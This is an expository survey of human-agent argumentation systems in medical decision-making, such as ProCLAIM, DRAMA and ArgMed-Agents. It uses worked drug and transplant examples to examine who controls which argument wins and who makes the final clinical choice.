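# Who decides when people and artificial agents argue together: human control and the final choice in human-agent argumentation, with medicine as the main case

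## What is decided when a person and an artificial agent argue together?

In human-agent argumentation, people and software agents exchange reasons to reach or prepare a decision. A system for this gives both a common format for their reasons, records which reasons count against which others, and usually computes which conclusions withstand the objections. The field grew out of computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as a contest between arguments. Many of its examples come from medicine because doctors work with incomplete information, disagree with one another, and can do harm that a timely objection would have prevented.

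In a typical case, a physician and an artificial agent with access to the patient's record and the treatment guidelines argue about whether to prescribe a drug. "Who decides?" is then several questions: who or what determines which reasons are considered, how much weight each one gets, which conclusion wins, when the exchange ends and what the patient receives. The same person or system need not decide all of these, and telling them apart requires a few concepts from argumentation research.

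### Arguments, attacks and semantics

An argument is a claim together with the reasons offered for it. One example is "prescribe drug X, because the patient has condition Y and X treats Y". Such arguments are defeasible: further information can defeat them even if every reason in them is true. One argument attacks another when it gives a reason to reject it. Xydis, Castagna and colleagues, in *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, distinguish attacks on a premise (the patient does not have Y), on the step from premises to conclusion (X treats Y in general, but not in patients with failing kidneys), and on the conclusion (do not prescribe X, because something else would be better).

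Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, showed how much one can work out while ignoring what the arguments are about. His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and the attacks between them, which one can draw as dots and arrows. A semantics is then a rule that computes from the drawing which arguments a reasoner may accept together. Dung builds his rules up in steps:

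- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot be enlarged without breaking one of these conditions. Every framework has at least one, and some have several that contradict each other. The grounded extension is a more cautious choice. In a finite framework, it can be found by accepting the arguments that have no attackers, adding the arguments they defend, and repeating until there is nothing left to add. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty. Dung associates preferred semantics with a credulous reasoner and grounded semantics with a sceptical one.

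### Two drugs and a contraindication

Let D be the argument for prescribing drug X and D′ the argument for prescribing an alternative. The patient will take only one of the two, so D and D′ attack each other. Grounded semantics starts from arguments that have no attacker, and here there are none, so it accepts neither. Preferred semantics gives two answers, {D} and {D′}, and does not rank them. Neither semantics settles which drug to prescribe, so someone has to choose.

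Now the physician adds A3, that the patient has a contraindication to X. A3 attacks D and nothing attacks A3, so the grounded procedure accepts A3 first. A3 defeats D, the only attacker of D′, so the procedure then accepts D′ too. Preferred semantics gives the same single set, so there is no choice left to make.

The example is adapted from *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026). There, two arguments jointly support medication X: the symptoms match condition Y, and X treats Y effectively. A physician challenges the second by raising a contraindication, which may change the conclusion to "avoid X, consider alternative". Here the alternative is a separate argument, which makes it easier to see when a choice remains. The underlying pattern comes from Dung, who begins with two people from warring countries. Each blames the other's government for blocking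 negotiations by refusing to recognize his own. Neither has the advantage until one adds that the other's government is a terrorist one, which justifies his own government's refusal. Dung takes his principle from the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best".

A further argument can undo the effect of the last one. Suppose a colleague adds A4, a test result showing that the contraindication does not apply to this patient. A4 attacks A3, and the deadlock returns.

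| Arguments in play | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| D, D′ | empty | {D} and {D′} |
| D, D′, A3 | {A3, D′} | {A3, D′} |
| D, D′, A3, A4 | {A4} | {A4, D} and {A4, D′} |
| D, A3 | {A3} | {A3} |

The bottom row shows that if nobody has put the alternative into the framework, the contraindication removes the recommendation of X and leaves nothing in its place. So whoever entered D′ also helped determine the result, perhaps long before the contraindication came up. The physician who added A3 settled the treatment without choosing which argument won.

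### Schemes and rules of dialogue

None of this explains why anyone would think of A3. The field usually explains this with argument schemes, which are recurring patterns of reasoning, each with a list of critical questions that one can raise against it. Panisson and Trajano, in *Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents*, write a scheme as a name, a conclusion, premises and critical questions. In their example, the premises are that Mary is a doctor, that doctors know about cancer, and that Mary asserts that smoking causes cancer. The conclusion is that smoking causes cancer. The critical questions include whether Mary is reliable and whether she did assert it.

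Decisions need a scheme for action, and Modgil gives one in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*: in circumstances S, doing A will have effect E, which achieves goal G and so promotes value V. The argument D fits this scheme. One critical question asks whether S holds, which here means whether the patient has condition Y. Another asks whether A has an undesirable side effect, and a physician answers yes to this by stating A3. A system that puts these questions to its users can therefore draw out objections they might not have thought of. Modgil also reports that in work on transplant decisions, the general schemes were often too generic to guide people in writing arguments, and developers had to make special versions about the safety of medical actions.

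Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues, in *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, distinguish two readings of an argument scheme, which differ in what happens when nobody asks the critical questions. On the first, the scheme supports its conclusion as soon as the premises hold, and a critical question matters only if it reveals an exception. On the second, the conclusion has no support until somebody has answered at least some of the questions. They suspect that the choice may make no difference to the computation, but it can affect the patient, because on the first reading D stands until someone mentions the contraindication. Panisson and Trajano's agents accept an argument only if their own knowledge supports a favourable answer to every critical question. This is safer, but gaps in an agent's knowledge can block a good argument.

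The exchange follows a dialogue game, a set of rules about which moves participants may make, in what order, and when the exchange ends. Each move has a sender, a type (assert, challenge, question, concede or retract) and content. The rules usually rely on a commitment store, a record of what each participant has said and still stands by. In some games, a physician who has asserted that the patient tolerates X must retract this before asserting the opposite.

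In the dialogues that Modgil describes, the arguments in the framework come from a public store of this kind, and one can recompute after each assertion whether the claim under discussion stands. Private beliefs have no effect until their owner voices them, so if a physician knows of the contraindication but thinks it too obvious to mention, D and D′ stay level. One can score such a dialogue by looking at which moves went unanswered, or by applying the semantics to everything in the store. The two scores are sure to agree only if the participants play "logically perfectly", so that somebody makes every argument that the store allows and the rules permit, which is unlikely on a busy ward.

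Dialogues also differ in purpose. Three types matter most here from the usual typology, by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion, with one party defending a thesis. An inquiry dialogue starts from an open question about what is true, and a deliberation dialogue starts from an open question about what to do. A single consultation can contain all three. Whether the patient has Y calls for inquiry, what to give her calls for deliberation, and a specialist who arrives convinced of X will try persuasion.

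A dialogue's purpose affects how it can end. In a persuasion system by the logician Henry Prakken, which Xydis and colleagues describe, the participant who made the opening claim wins if that claim survives the replies. In one of the inquiry systems they cover, the participants pool their commitments, and the claim holds if the argument for it is undefeated. In a deliberation system adapted from Prakken's, the participants put forward several proposals, and the outcome no longer follows directly from their moves. Its designers therefore had to add a "winning function" that selects one of the proposed actions, or none. Choosing a treatment is deliberation, so the question of who supplies that function, or stands in for it, arises in nearly every medical system.

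### Where control can lie

There are five points at which a person, an agent or a fixed rule can control the result.

- Which arguments enter. Xydis and colleagues contrast one-way systems, in which the user can query the arguments but cannot alter the knowledge behind them, with two-way systems, in which she can. Only a two-way system lets the physician add A3. Even then something may stand at the gate, as the mediator agent does in ProCLAIM, a system for arguing about donor organs.
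- How the arguments weigh against each other. In many systems, Modgil explains, an attack fails if the attacker ranks strictly below its target. Rank D above D′ and the deadlock vanishes: D still attacks D′, D′ no longer has an effective attack on D, and X wins. The ranking may reflect the reliability of sources, the certainty of premises or the values at stake. Other systems attach numerical strengths to arguments.
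- Which argument prevails. Grounded semantics leaves the original deadlock alone, while preferred semantics turns it into a menu from which a person, a vote or a winning function must pick. A designer usually selects the semantics, well before any patient appears.
- When discussion closes. Stop after the first two arguments and there is a tie, stop after A3 and the alternative wins, stop after A4 and there is a tie again. Some systems end after a fixed number of turns. One inquiry system ends when both participants have made a closing move, one straight after the other.
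- Who acts. Somebody writes the prescription. D′ may have won, and the physician may still order another test or give nothing at all.

A system can weigh considerations even when it appears only to count them. For a drug choice, Girle and colleagues list as relevant factors efficacy, side effects, interactions with other drugs, contraindications, the patient's past experience with the drug, cost, official recommendations, local policy, and whether the drug is proprietary or generic. They suggest that a system could rank the candidate drugs by the net number of considerations in their favour. But a plain count gives a contraindication the same weight as a high price, which no physician would accept if it were stated explicitly.

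Girle and colleagues explain why closing an argument matters with a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. A conclusion is justified if the reasoning so far has been correct, and warranted if no further reasoning would permanently overturn it. A clinician with a patient in front of her has to settle for a justified conclusion, because waiting can also do harm. The chapter gives the example of a pilot whose support system needs another minute while the plane is going down.

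The phrase "final choice of argument" has three meanings. It can mean the argument that a user puts forward, the argument that wins, or the action that someone takes. In the example, the physician may put forward A3, D′ may win, and the patient may leave without a drug. A designer who promises that "the user makes the final choice" could mean any of these, but letting a user pick her next remark from a menu gives her much less control than letting her pick the treatment. For questions of control, the final choice is best understood as the step that determines which argument wins, and therefore which action the system recommends or someone takes.

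Formal authority is the right to make that final choice, under the system's rules or under the law. Actual influence is how far a participant's contribution changes the outcome, whoever holds the right. A participant can easily have one without the other. If the agent finds the contraindication in the record and enters A3, and the physician then signs for the alternative, she has the authority, but the agent's argument changed the outcome. If instead a rule applies grounded semantics automatically and nobody may override it, formal authority lies with the rule, but the physician still influences the outcome if she contributes her knowledge of the contraindication.

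When arguments form a graph, a rough way to test whether a contribution influenced the answer is to delete it and recompute. Deleting A3 changes the answer from the alternative to a tie, so A3 mattered. The test fails when two participants independently supply objections that are each sufficient, because deleting either objection changes nothing. It is also of little use when a physician reads a list of arguments and decides in her head, since she may have weighed every argument or simply gone along with the first.

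Girle and colleagues describe both sides of this distinction without naming it. They advise designers to present advice so that "final decisions are clearly left to people", but they also warn that users tend to treat automated systems as authorities uncritically, and that long use can make people less alert to a system's peculiarities. Their main medical example is CAPSULE, a prescribing aid developed at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. CAPSULE gives the doctor a list of suggested drugs with arguments for and against each one. The doctor weighs these arguments however he or she likes and chooses the drug. The doctor clearly has formal authority over the choice, but the system produces the list, and the doctor has to remember any drug it leaves out.

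### From joint deliberation to language models

In a chapter from the early 2000s, Girle and colleagues argue that advisers and decision makers should deliberate together. Good advice, they say, requires more than expertise. The decision maker must be able to understand it, access the information and reasoning behind it, and discuss unusual details with the adviser. A system that allows no discussion gives advice that is "authoritarian rather than authoritative". They also argue that computers should support decisions and people should make them. Outside a few narrow domains, such as choosing a drug for a known condition, there is no known limit to the considerations that might matter, so no one can claim that a program has covered them all.

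Their central claim is that a decision maker who supplies local information and questions the advice will reach a more considered decision that is more likely to be correct. They argue for this but do not test it, and they acknowledge that a test would be difficult because a patient who receives one treatment usually cannot show what another would have done. Modgil draws indirect support from the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that human reasoning evolved for producing and evaluating arguments in communication. On their account, people reasoning alone look for support for what they already believe, but they catch one another's errors when they reason together and share an interest in the right answer. The theory is about people arguing with each other, so an artificial partner may not bring the same benefit. That depends partly on whether the person argues back.

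At the time, Girle and colleagues knew of no formal system for open-ended deliberation. Xydis and colleagues report that the first was the Deliberation Dialogue Framework. Its stages are opening, informing, proposing, considering, revising, recommending, confirming and closing. Participants may take them in almost any order and return to them, which is closer to how a clinical team talks than a strict sequence would be.

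A second line of work began with maps of human discussions. In *Software Agents in Support of Human Argument Mapping*, Buckingham Shum, Sierhuis and colleagues (2010) used the phrase "human-agent argumentation" for what they hoped to build. They started from Compendium, a program in which people lay out questions, possible answers, and the points for and against each answer. In their guiding scenario, an analyst studies how climate change may affect commodity markets while agents search colleagues' maps and online discussions for related material. The agents' suggestions determine what she sees, but she decides which of them are relevant and adds those to her own map.

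The same researchers also built a version in which agents argued among themselves, using Brahms, an agent language developed at NASA. Control worked differently in this version. A facilitator agent checked each contribution and admitted it only if it did not duplicate an earlier one, and discussion lasted for a preset time. The participating agents could then decide the outcome in a separate step, which programmers had to write for each application. The researchers tested the system by simulating the online chats in which American meteorologists agree on a storm forecast for air traffic. In the real chats, the forecaster from the Aviation Weather Center presents a first forecast, invites changes and produces the final version, so a human institution had already settled who had the last word. The prototype put agents in all the roles. It showed that agents could conduct such a discussion in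 this format, which was a step towards argument between agents and people, but no people took part in the simulated discussion.

For decades, formal systems needed arguments in a formal notation, which physicians do not use when they speak. Large language models have made this less of an obstacle. Panisson and Trajano, at a workshop in December 2025, described agents that use a language model to translate ordinary sentences into instances of a scheme, which a symbolic program then evaluates. They report good translations for simple arguments, and better ones for complex arguments when the model has more examples. The model also fills in premises that people leave unsaid, such as the premise that doctors know about health in "the doctor told me to stop smoking, so I should." This is convenient, but it can shift control over which arguments enter the framework. If the model supplies a premise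 that the physician did not intend, the framework will contain an argument under her name that she did not make.

Vasileiou and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. A language model proposes arguments and the relations between them, a formal solver computes which arguments are acceptable, and people can inspect and change the result. They call such designs contestable architectures. In medicine, they want the agent to make sure all the relevant evidence comes up, while the physician keeps control over how to weigh it for the particular patient. These are proposals, and they say existing prototypes work only in constrained settings. They point out that current benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from text, and do not show whether a person and an agent decide better together than either would alone, or whether checking the agent's arguments takes longer than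 doing the work unaided. They also leave open who should start the dialogue, how to resolve disagreements, and when to stop.

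## Who chooses the winning argument when a rule or an agent settles the dispute?

Some designers decide in advance that software will settle the dispute. The program determines which moves are allowed, which arguments count and which conclusion stands, so people affect the outcome only through what they contribute. One of the most detailed designs of this kind concerns donor organs.

### One organ in CARREL+

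CARREL is a design for an organisation of software agents that would help run the transplant process by selecting recipients, allocating organs, checking compliance with the law and planning delivery. Its extension, CARREL+, lets transplant physicians in different places deliberate over whether an organ is viable for transplant. They have little time, because a heart must reach its recipient within four or five hours and a lung within five or six. The designers believed such deliberation could safely reduce the number of organs hospitals discard. A doctor on the recipient's side may know how to manage a danger in an organ when the doctor at the donor's hospital does not.

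The deliberation follows a model called ProCLAIM. *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions* gives its mediator agent three tasks. The mediator tells participants which moves are valid at each stage, decides whether the arguments they submit are relevant enough to accept, and evaluates the accepted arguments to assess whether the proposed action should go ahead. It draws on four stores of knowledge:

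- a repository of argument schemes, which defines the moves;
- guideline knowledge, which holds the established criteria for accepting a donor's organ;
- a case base of earlier transplants and the arguments given in them;
- a record of the participants' roles and of the transplant units' reputations.

In the designers' example, a coordinator on the donor side opposes using an organ because the donor had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. The bacterium *Streptococcus viridans* caused it, and the recipient could catch the same infection. A second coordinator considers the organ viable. V stands for the argument for viability, and I stands for the infection argument, which attacks V.

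Suppose the recipient side replies that penicillin after the operation will prevent the infection (P). The scheme's critical questions prompt a check for side effects, which shows that the recipient is allergic to penicillin (L). The recipient side then proposes another antibiotic, teicoplanin (T). L defeats P, but T still defeats I, so V stands and the organ is viable. The two clinicians reached this result together, each with only part of the relevant information, and it holds under both grounded and preferred semantics.

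If the donor side argues that teicoplanin will not reliably prevent this infection (E), then T and E attack each other. Grounded semantics accepts only L and leaves the organ's viability open, while preferred semantics gives two complete positions, {L, T, V} and {L, E, I}. The mediator's stored guidelines, past cases or unit reputations then decide between them. The organ is viable if they favour T and not viable if they favour E.

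A clinician can intervene in this exchange by proposing, objecting, or supplying a fact such as the allergy, but the mediator decides which kinds of argument she may put forward, whether hers is relevant, and how much weight her unit's reputation adds to it. Her profession has some indirect control, since doctors write the guidelines and their operations supply the case base. After the exchange, a surgeon can still decline an organ that the mediator has assessed as viable. It is harder to save an organ assessed as non-viable, because it stays usable for only hours and disputing the assessment takes up that time.

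Each store also favours some arguments over others. The schemes that Modgil describes for transplant decisions concern the safety of medical actions. If none of them covers a recipient's willingness to risk an infection rather than keep waiting, nobody can raise that willingness in a form the mediator will accept. The case base can show how earlier transplants of doubtful organs turned out, but a discarded organ has no outcome, so the cases cannot show that a past refusal was a mistake. Reputation can make the same argument win for a famous unit and lose for an obscure one, which is reasonable if reputation reflects a unit's accuracy but unfair to the patient if it reflects the unit's size.

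### DRAMA and the price of aspirin

ProCLAIM has opposing parties, but the agent that Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil describe in *Argumentation for Decision Support* builds both sides of the case itself. The agent, DRAMA (Deliberative Reasoning with Arguments about Actions), queries six ordinary databases and knowledge bases, which cover treatments, local policy, safety, the patient, costs and efficacy. It turns the facts and rules they return into arguments and reaches a decision.

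DRAMA uses the scheme for action described earlier, in which an action promotes a value, and these values help determine whether one argument's attack on another succeeds. An attack that nobody can answer settles a question about what is true, but people deciding what to do are partly free to choose their aims. A doctor may accept that a drug's high price is a reason against prescribing it and still prescribe it. A value-based argumentation framework therefore uses a ranking of the values, called an audience. An attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's, and an attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds.

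The example patient is 72, has a history of gastritis and is at risk from blood clots. Atkinson and colleagues stress that the medicine is only illustrative. DRAMA starts from the option of doing nothing, which must be rejected. The treatment source suggests aspirin, which stops platelets from sticking together. DRAMA then requests alternatives and receives clopidogrel, which has the same effect, and streptokinase, which helps to disperse clots. All three drugs promote the same value, efficacy, and attack one another, so ranking values cannot decide between them. DRAMA therefore applies local policy, which puts the platelet drugs first because they may have fewer side effects, and aspirin ahead of clopidogrel because it is cheaper.

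Aspirin is the preferred treatment until DRAMA raises the remaining critical questions. According to the safety source, aspirin could cause an ulcer in a patient with gastritis who takes nothing to reduce stomach acid. Clopidogrel exceeds the budget. Streptokinase has a 30 per cent chance of success in patients over 49, and the efficacy source requires more than 75 per cent. Which treatment wins now depends on the audience.

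| Ranking of values | What stands |
|---|---|
| Safety and cost both above efficacy | Doing nothing, which the designers rule out |
| Safety above efficacy, efficacy above cost | Clopidogrel, over budget |
| Cost above efficacy, efficacy above safety | Aspirin, with the risk of an ulcer |
| Efficacy above both | Aspirin, because local policy prefers it |

DRAMA can avoid this choice by looking for another argument. The objection to aspirin depends on the assumption that the patient takes no acid-reducing drug, so DRAMA checks whether one is available and finds a proton pump inhibitor. The new argument and the objection it attacks both concern safety, so the attack succeeds for every audience. Aspirin now wins under all four rankings, and the designers conclude that any audience should recognise it as the preferred treatment.

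This is an advantage of a systematic procedure, since a hurried doctor might have traded the ulcer against the budget without noticing that she did not have to. But "any audience" is too broad. An audience that ranks efficacy above cost has no objection to clopidogrel, and aspirin beats it only because of an existing local policy of choosing the cheaper drug. Without that policy, the two drugs are tied. Cost therefore enters twice, because the audience can rank it as a value but cannot rank the policy. Cost may be a sensible tie-breaker, but an audience that ranks it last would want to know that it decided the result.

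The earlier version of the design, in *Value Added* by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil, made this easier to see. It entered each policy preference into the graph as a separate argument, such as "aspirin is preferred to clopidogrel", and gave it the lowest-ranked value, "choice". The later version deletes the attacks made by the less favoured drugs. The same drug wins and the graph is tidier, but someone who inspects the graph can no longer see that anybody expressed a preference.

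The 75 per cent threshold is also a judgement. Because the objection to streptokinase and the argument for it both concern efficacy, the objection succeeds under every ranking. Yet a 30 per cent chance of success may be much better than none when every other drug is unacceptable. To bring streptokinase back, someone would have to challenge the threshold, and none of DRAMA's five critical questions does that. DRAMA also does not check the information from its sources, because its designers assume it is true. If the record wrongly lists gastritis, the patient gets an unnecessary second drug.

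No clinician takes part in the example. The designers say that DRAMA may start with a ranking of the values or work one out as it deliberates, and that it may be "allowed to exceed budget if necessary". Someone at the hospital has to give that permission, presumably before this patient arrives. The designers accept that risking aspirin may be the best option if the budget is rigid and no acid-reducing drug can be found. Many doctors would expect to make that decision themselves.

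### ArgMed-Agents

DRAMA needs people to write its medical rules. *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces those rules with language models. A generator proposes a decision, using a scheme that links facts about the patient to a goal and a treatment. A verifier then asks and answers critical questions about the proposal: is there evidence that the treatment promotes the goal, does it have side effects, can it achieve the goal, and are there alternatives? If an answer is unfavourable, the verifier returns the reason and the generator writes a new argument, which counts as an attack on the old one. When the exchange ends, a third agent, the reasoner, passes the graph of arguments and attacks to a symbolic solver, an ordinary program that finds the largest coherent sets of acceptable arguments.

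Hong and colleagues treat language models as good at single steps but poor at long chains of reasoning, so they use the models to supply the steps and the solver to make the final selection. They do not expect every argument to be correct.

One of their examples is an exam question about which drug would prevent recurrent one-sided headaches in an 18-year-old woman who also has essential tremor, a condition that makes the hands shake. The agents proposed valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. They also gave two arguments against valproic acid, that it can harm the liver and a developing fetus and that it could worsen her tremor. The solver removed valproic acid and returned the other two drugs as options, adding only that she should not take both.

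The rules, rather than the medical evidence, exclude valproic acid and leave the other two drugs tied. The argument about tremor is only that doctors should use valproic acid "with caution", but it counts as an attack in the graph, and a successful attack excludes the drug altogether. The rules also forbid an argument for a decision to attack an argument for a belief, so the benefits of valproic acid, however large, can never outweigh a warning about it. Propranolol is also a standard treatment for essential tremor, which gives a doctor an obvious reason to choose it over the other remaining drug, but the graph contains only attacks, so it cannot count a further benefit in a drug's favour.

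Hong and colleagues tested ArgMed-Agents on 300 questions drawn at random from each of two datasets, after leaving out general-knowledge questions. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and PubMedQA contains research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe using an abstract. The researchers compared ArgMed-Agents with direct answers from the same models and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

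| Model and method | MedQA (% correct) | PubMedQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 52.7 | 68.4 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 48.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5, ArgMed-Agents | 62.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4, direct | 67.8 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 71.4 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4, ArgMed-Agents | 83.3 | 81.6 |

These figures are dated, because much stronger models have replaced both of those tested. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. With GPT-4 and 300 questions, ArgMed-Agents' 12-point lead over chain of thought on MedQA is too large to attribute to chance, though its 4-point lead on PubMedQA could well be chance. But ArgMed-Agents also had up to eight turns of dialogue to revise an answer. Hong and colleagues did not test a version with the same number of turns and no argumentation framework, so the solver's contribution is unknown. The generator and the verifier were also the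 same model with different prompts, so if the generator misses a contraindication because the model lacks that information, the verifier will probably miss it too.

Hong and colleagues tested the explanations without clinicians, by training a language model to predict the system's decision from the record of its reasoning. The model was correct in 91 per cent of 100 cases for ArgMed-Agents with GPT-4, compared with 73 per cent for chain of thought and 95 per cent for an older rule-based system from the same team. This shows that the decision follows from the record. They also claim that the explanations increase users' confidence, but testing that would require a study with users, and more confidence would be welcome only when the answer is right.

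The most important result for the question of control concerns cases in which the solver accepts no decision. Hong and colleagues conjectured that this happens exactly when the reasoning contains an error, which would make an empty result a natural signal to call a doctor. They found identifiable errors in 63 per cent of such cases, so more than a third of the signals were false or at least unexplained. The conjecture also implies that the reasoning contains no error whenever the solver accepts a decision, and this matters more to a patient. But a solver checks only whether arguments fit together, and false arguments can do so too. GPT-4 with ArgMed-Agents still got one MedQA question in six wrong, and the paper does not report how many of those wrong answers came with fully coherent arguments.

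### Later clinical systems

More recent designs check more carefully what enters the graph. In *MedCollab* (Zhan et al., 2026), specialist agents argue for diagnoses over several rounds until they reach a consensus. A verifier accepts a diagnosis only if its key claims link to at least one piece of evidence from the patient's record and one piece of medical knowledge. This would stop some of the invented claims that ArgMed-Agents could let through. However, the medical knowledge may come either from the research database PubMed or from the language model's own memory, so part of the support for a model's claim can come from the model itself. A specialist agent also has to leave the discussion if it finds no condition in its field that the evidence supports. A cardiology agent that finds nothing wrong with the heart therefore drops out, although its negative finding might be a good reason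 to doubt another agent's diagnosis.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a language model writes a tree of arguments for and against each option before any particular case comes up. It attaches to each argument the conditions under which it applies. For a clinical intervention, one critical question is whether the patient is free of contraindications. The arguments carry numerical strengths, and a software setting determines the option's own starting strength. The option can start at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments move it up or down, or it can receive a score of its own like any other argument. A clinician who sees only the final strength cannot tell how much of it came from the starting score.

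*Application of Artificial Intelligence for the Retrieval, Processing and Generation of Knowledge* (Villarroya-Martínez, 2026), a doctoral proposal presented at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS 2026, plans four agents: one coordinates the deliberation, one retrieves evidence from records and literature, one builds the argument graph, and one applies the semantics and measures the quality of the arguments. None of the four roles belongs to a clinician. The proposal has no results yet, but it points out that researchers have no shared measure of a good medical argument. One could judge an argument by the strength of its evidence, its agreement with guidelines, its attention to safety or its fit with what the patient wants, and these criteria can conflict. The proposal also leaves the semantics open, "for example, grounded or preferred".

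### Can a rule be neutral?

That last choice sounds technical, and the case for computing the outcome depends partly on it being so. A solver always gives the same answer to the same arguments, whether or not a senior colleague is in the room. It can also answer quickly, which matters when a donated organ stays usable for only a few hours. Anyone who doubts the answer can trace the attacks between arguments that led to it, which they can't do when a doctor decides in her head. But if a language model writes different arguments about the same patient on another day, the solver may compute a different answer.

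The main objection is that a rule for settling disputes has to favour somebody, and the people who choose it may not notice that they are making a value judgement. In the tie over teicoplanin, grounded semantics leaves the question undecided, but an organ that nobody accepts as viable will soon be useless, so the effect is the same as a rejection. This protects the patient from an infection but may deprive them of the transplant. DRAMA, by contrast, rules out doing nothing from the start, which suits a patient in immediate danger but would be a poor rule for someone who might recover untreated. In each system the designer has decided what happens when the arguments do not settle the dispute, and that decision cannot be left to the semantics.

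Some recent work outside medicine tests the choice of semantics. *ArgRE* (2026), on software agents that negotiate the requirements for new systems, compares the same system under grounded semantics and under preferred semantics, with a list of priorities to pick among the preferred extensions. It includes specially written conflicts in which the two semantics may give different results. Other designers simply pick one, such as grounded semantics in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026).

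DRAMA's design answers part of the objection well. The system keeps safety, cost and efficacy apart and labels each argument with the value behind it, so a user can weigh or discount each perspective. It can also compute the result for every ranking of these values, which shows whether a disagreement about them changes the treatment. Few ward discussions are as explicit about values. However, this answer covers only values that the designers have turned into a ranking, and not the policy that favoured the cheaper drug or the threshold that excluded streptokinase, which had more effect on the result in the example than the ranking did.

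ProCLAIM's design suggests another reply, that the mediator applies the profession's standards rather than its own. Guidelines and past cases do carry more authority than a programmer's preferences. But when the guidelines conflict with the cases, something has to determine which prevails, so the question of who chooses arises again.

Hong and colleagues make the more modest claim that their system is a tool to support professionals, and they leave feedback from physicians and patients to future work. Villarroya-Martínez wants preferences between arguments to be principled and transparent. She also plans to identify when her system cannot reach an acceptable conclusion, for example because the evidence is strongly contradictory or data are missing. A doctor would have to take over in those cases, and a system that identified them reliably would be safer than one that always produced a winning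 argument.

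## How do systems give the last word to a person or a group?

Other designers leave the final choice to people. Depending on the design, this may be the person who made the proposal, a named clinician, the user who receives a recommendation, or the whole group. The designs also differ in how they treat unanswered objections, which can matter to the patient as much as who decides.

### The participant who made the proposal

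In the simplest arrangement, everyone argues until nobody has anything to add, and then one participant chooses. Elizabeth Black and Katie Atkinson developed a system of this kind. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) describes it as combining an inquiry dialogue about what to believe with a persuasion dialogue about how best to reach one participant's goal. That participant, the proponent, makes the final decision according to personal preference once all the arguments are in.

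In the earlier drug example, the physician might be the proponent and the agent her partner. They would first establish whether the contraindication to drug X applies to this patient. If a test shows that it does not, X and the alternative are tied again, and the physician's preference breaks the tie. It makes sense to settle the facts together and leave the preference to the physician, because people can pool what they know about a patient's kidneys but may never agree on how much nausea a faster recovery is worth.

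However, the rule gives the choice to the proponent, which can be a software agent as easily as a person. If an agent makes the proposal, its preferences decide the outcome. A patient who only answers questions about her symptoms influences what the others believe, but her preferences do not affect the choice. As Shaheen and colleagues describe it, the rule also does not require the proponent to explain the choice to those who argued against it.

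### A doctor who missed the meeting

*Mixed-Initiative Argumentation*, by Chang, Ghose and Miller, does require an explanation. It starts from a discussion between three surgeons and two radiation oncologists about a patient with early cancer on one side of the larynx. The first surgeon wants to remove the larynx, which cures 99 per cent of patients, and the other two surgeons agree. One of the oncologists objects that the patient would have no voice, and says that radiotherapy cures 97 per cent of patients and leaves about 97 per cent with a good voice. The oncologist adds that surgeons can still remove the larynx in the 3 per cent for whom radiotherapy fails, and that this will cure most of them.

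Chang and colleagues think radiotherapy should clearly come first, and the figures support them. If surgery cures more than half of that 3 per cent, the overall cure rate is above 98.5 per cent, less than half a percentage point below the rate for immediate removal.

The surgeons then suggest a hemi-laryngectomy, which removes only part of the larynx. The same oncologist has performed many of these, with a cure rate of 97 per cent. The second oncologist warns that the patient is over 75 and may not recover from an operation, but the first replies that the patient is in extremely good condition. One surgeon points out that the team has always chosen a hemi-laryngectomy in the past. Another answers that in new research from a leading institution, only 50 per cent of patients had an acceptable voice afterwards.

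The patient's physician makes the final decision, not these five specialists, even though the physician neither took part in the discussion nor heard it. If the physician chooses the hemi-laryngectomy, they must give arguments for it and answer every attack on that choice, including the one about the patient's voice, because the system stores the specialists' arguments. Without a record of the discussion, arguments for the operation would be enough.

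Chang and colleagues run the usual computation in both directions. In "decision generation", the system computes which arguments win from its stored arguments, attacks and preferences. In "decision justification", the user names the winning arguments, and the system looks for the smallest change to its stored knowledge that would make them win. The change can be a new argument, a different set of attacks or a different preference.

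A reduced version of the larynx case shows how this works. Let H be the argument for the hemi-laryngectomy, R the argument for radiotherapy, and V the report of poor voices after the operation. H and R attack each other, and V attacks H. Nothing attacks V, so V and R win. The physician, who wants H to win, has two ways to get there:

- The physician can add an argument N, for example that the surgeon who would operate gets much better voices than the report describes. N defeats V, which leaves H and R tied, so the system must also record a preference for H over R.
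- The system can reverse the attack between V and H, so that H now attacks V, and delete R's attack on H. H then wins, but nothing in the record explains why the objection about the voice failed.

Chang and colleagues state a theorem that whichever of the stored arguments the user names as winners, some revision of the attacks between the arguments will make them the only winning set. The formalism therefore puts no limit on what the physician may decide. Whether the record contains a real reason for the decision depends on how the software collects it.

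*Mixed-Initiative Argumentation*, a companion paper by Chang, Miller and Ghose (2010), describes how their prototype collects reasons by repeated questioning. The system first recommends a treatment. A specialist who rejects it must choose another and support it with arguments, giving the strength of the evidence and any literature used. The system then recalculates. If its recommendation still differs from the specialist's choice, it presents its findings and asks for more justification, and this repeats until the two match. The specialist's arguments, attacks and preferences take priority over those already in the system.

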